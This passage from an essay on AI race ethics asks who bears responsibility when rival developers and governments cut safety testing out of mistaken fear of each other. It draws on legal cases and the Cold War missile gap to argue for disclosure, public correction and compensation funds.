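Some people also profit from the belief. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company had a $249 million deal with the Defense Department. He may well have believed this claim, and it may have been true, but someone who stands to gain from alarming a government should take more care than a disinterested expert and should disclose that interest.

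Spreading the belief is much worse when the speaker knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true. Officials who act on a lie have not made an informed choice, so by Hart and Honoré's test their decision does not relieve the liar of responsibility. The officials may also be to blame if they could easily have checked the claim.

A promoter can be responsible even if dozens of others were saying the same thing and one voice made no difference. If five people push a parked car off a cliff when three could have done it, none of them was needed, but nobody would say that none of them was responsible. The promoters have a better defence if officials would have feared China without any lobbying. Any who lied would then be responsible for lying, but not for the policy.

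### The rival and the latecomers

B had a better reason for its belief in July than A had in April, because A had cut its tests and said it was racing. This makes B's fear easier to excuse, but B responded by endangering people who had nothing to do with A.

Farrell's account of self-defence in *What Should We Say about Contrived 'Self-Defense' Defenses?* shows what was wrong with this. Farrell argues that if someone wrongfully makes it necessary that either he or an innocent person will be harmed, the innocent person may make the harm fall on the wrongdoer, as long as the two harms are roughly proportional. On this account, B could shift the harm onto A, for example by reporting A to a regulator or telling A's customers that the new system was barely tested, but it could not shift the harm onto the public. Farrell thinks it is harder to say who made the harm necessary when someone provoked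 the attack he is resisting, as Bertha did. That may complicate matters between A and B, but the public provoked neither of them.

If the Chinese government joins a race to superintelligence, American provocation may help excuse that decision, to the extent that the government acted out of fear. But both countries would be endangering people in Brazil or Kenya, and each government would be answerable to them for the risk it added.

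Suppose a new company, D, enters the race in November. D did not frighten anyone into starting, so it did not create the pressure it now faces. But it knew about the race and could have stayed out. It is responsible for the danger it adds and for any further haste it should have expected to cause, though not for what A and B did before it existed.

Most latecomers are employees. An engineer who joins A in November may say that someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job. If she is right, her decision makes little difference to the danger, but she is still helping to build the system. Her responsibility depends on what she knows and what she can change. A junior engineer who reports a problem may have done enough, but a head of research who could delay the release has to do more.

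### When both sides made the same mistake

Suppose that in April A and B both buy large numbers of chips for their customers, and each wrongly concludes that the other is racing. Both cut their tests on the same day. In July each learns that the other's chips were for customers, but also that the other has cut its tests. Each now says that it is racing because of the other.

Neither can say that about April, when each relied only on a chip order. They are equally to blame if they were equally careless, but one might have tried harder to find out what the other was doing.

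From July, both companies are under real pressure, and each has a better excuse than A had in the original story. Even if A had kept its long tests, B would have cut its own because it was mistaken about A's chips. So A did not create the pressure it is under, and neither did B. But each would now restore its tests if it knew the other would too, so each is helping to keep the race going. If both carry on without proposing this, both are answerable for the months that follow.

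It is more useful to ask what each government knew when it made each decision, and whether the other's conduct influenced it, than to ask who started the race. Rival governments often argue about this, and each can usually find some earlier step by the other. It wouldn't matter much if government A had moved a week earlier, as long as government B had not heard about it.

The people in danger have a complaint against both sides. In *R v Gnango* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered a gunfight in a London car park. Another man had shot at Armel Gnango, who fired back, and one of the other man's bullets killed Magda Pniewska, a care worker walking home. The court restored Gnango's murder conviction, although he had fired neither the first shot nor the fatal one. The ruling depended on the view that the two men had in effect agreed to shoot at each other, and companies A and B made no such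 agreement. But neither gunman could have given Pniewska's family a satisfactory answer by blaming the other, and the same is true of two companies that endanger the same public.

### A leader who inherits the race

In the original story, A frightened B into racing. In January A's board hires a new chief executive from outside. She did not misread the chip order or cut the tests, and B is already racing when she arrives. If the pressure would excuse a company that had done nothing to cause it, it can also excuse her, though it could not excuse her predecessor.

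Changing its leaders does not reduce A's responsibility for the race. A company keeps its debts and contracts when its leaders change, and A has also kept the customers it won by releasing its system early. The new chief executive can truthfully deny starting the race personally, but not on the company's behalf.

English law makes a similar distinction between a police officer and a police force. In 1998 an officer in Sussex shot and killed James Ashley, who was unarmed, during a raid on his home. According to the barristers' chambers 5RB, the judge at the officer's murder trial directed an acquittal because there was too little evidence to disprove self-defence. Ashley's family also sued the chief constable, and in 2008 the House of Lords allowed their battery claim to go to trial. It held that in a civil case, a mistaken belief in danger must be reasonable as well as honest. Under the Police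 Act 1996, people bring such claims against the current chief constable, and the damages come from police funds. A chief constable may therefore have to answer for a shooting that happened before he took the job, even if no one accuses him of wrongdoing.

The new chief executive's excuse will weaken with time. In her first week she has to rely on what her staff tell her. After a few months she has had a chance to read the files and learn that B had planned long tests until A frightened it. If she keeps the tests short without telling B about the mistake or offering to return to long tests together, that is her own decision, and she can no longer put all the blame on her predecessor.

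John F. Kennedy was in a comparable position with the missile gap, although he had helped to spread the belief in it during the 1960 election campaign. In February 1961, weeks after he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour. The White House disowned the remark. By the autumn Kennedy's officials knew the United States was well ahead, but the country still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy could blame earlier officials for the original mistake, but it did not excuse the missiles he ordered after learning the truth.

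### What answering involves

The chief constable had already agreed to pay the damages Ashley's family could prove, but the family wanted a court to decide whether the shooting was unlawful. People who have been wronged often want an explanation as well as money.

A should therefore begin by disclosing why it believed B was racing. It could publish the report on the chips and a record of who doubted it. If publishing them would expose B's trade secrets, A could show the evidence to an independent examiner, who would publish the conclusions. Governments could do the same when they need to protect intelligence sources. If the American agencies that found no evidence of a Chinese AGI project had said so publicly at the time, later claims might have been easier to judge.

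If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the people who relied on it should correct it where their audience will notice. A company that announced a race in a full-page advertisement should not correct the claim in a footnote. The wording also matters, because a correction that emphasizes one side's lead may alarm the other. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, ended talk of a missile gap with a speech about how far ahead the United States was. Some historians think the speech contributed to the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year. A should tell B that A misread the chip order, not that B is far behind. Even if B doesn't believe the correction, the public has a right to it.

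A and B should also compensate people harmed by their haste, even if nobody can prove which company caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both men liable unless one could show that he had not fired the pellet. This rule would suit a case in which two barely tested systems were running and one of them caused a disaster.

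Compensation after a disaster may come too late. A company worth $50 billion that does $500 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and nobody can compensate the dead. Governments could instead require developers to buy insurance or set money aside before they release a system. In the American nuclear industry, if an accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers, the operators of other reactors have to contribute. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety tests.

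Most of the people A put at risk may never be harmed, and it would be hard to work out how much to pay them. But A can still restore some of the protection it took from them by withdrawing its system and completing the other twelve months of tests.
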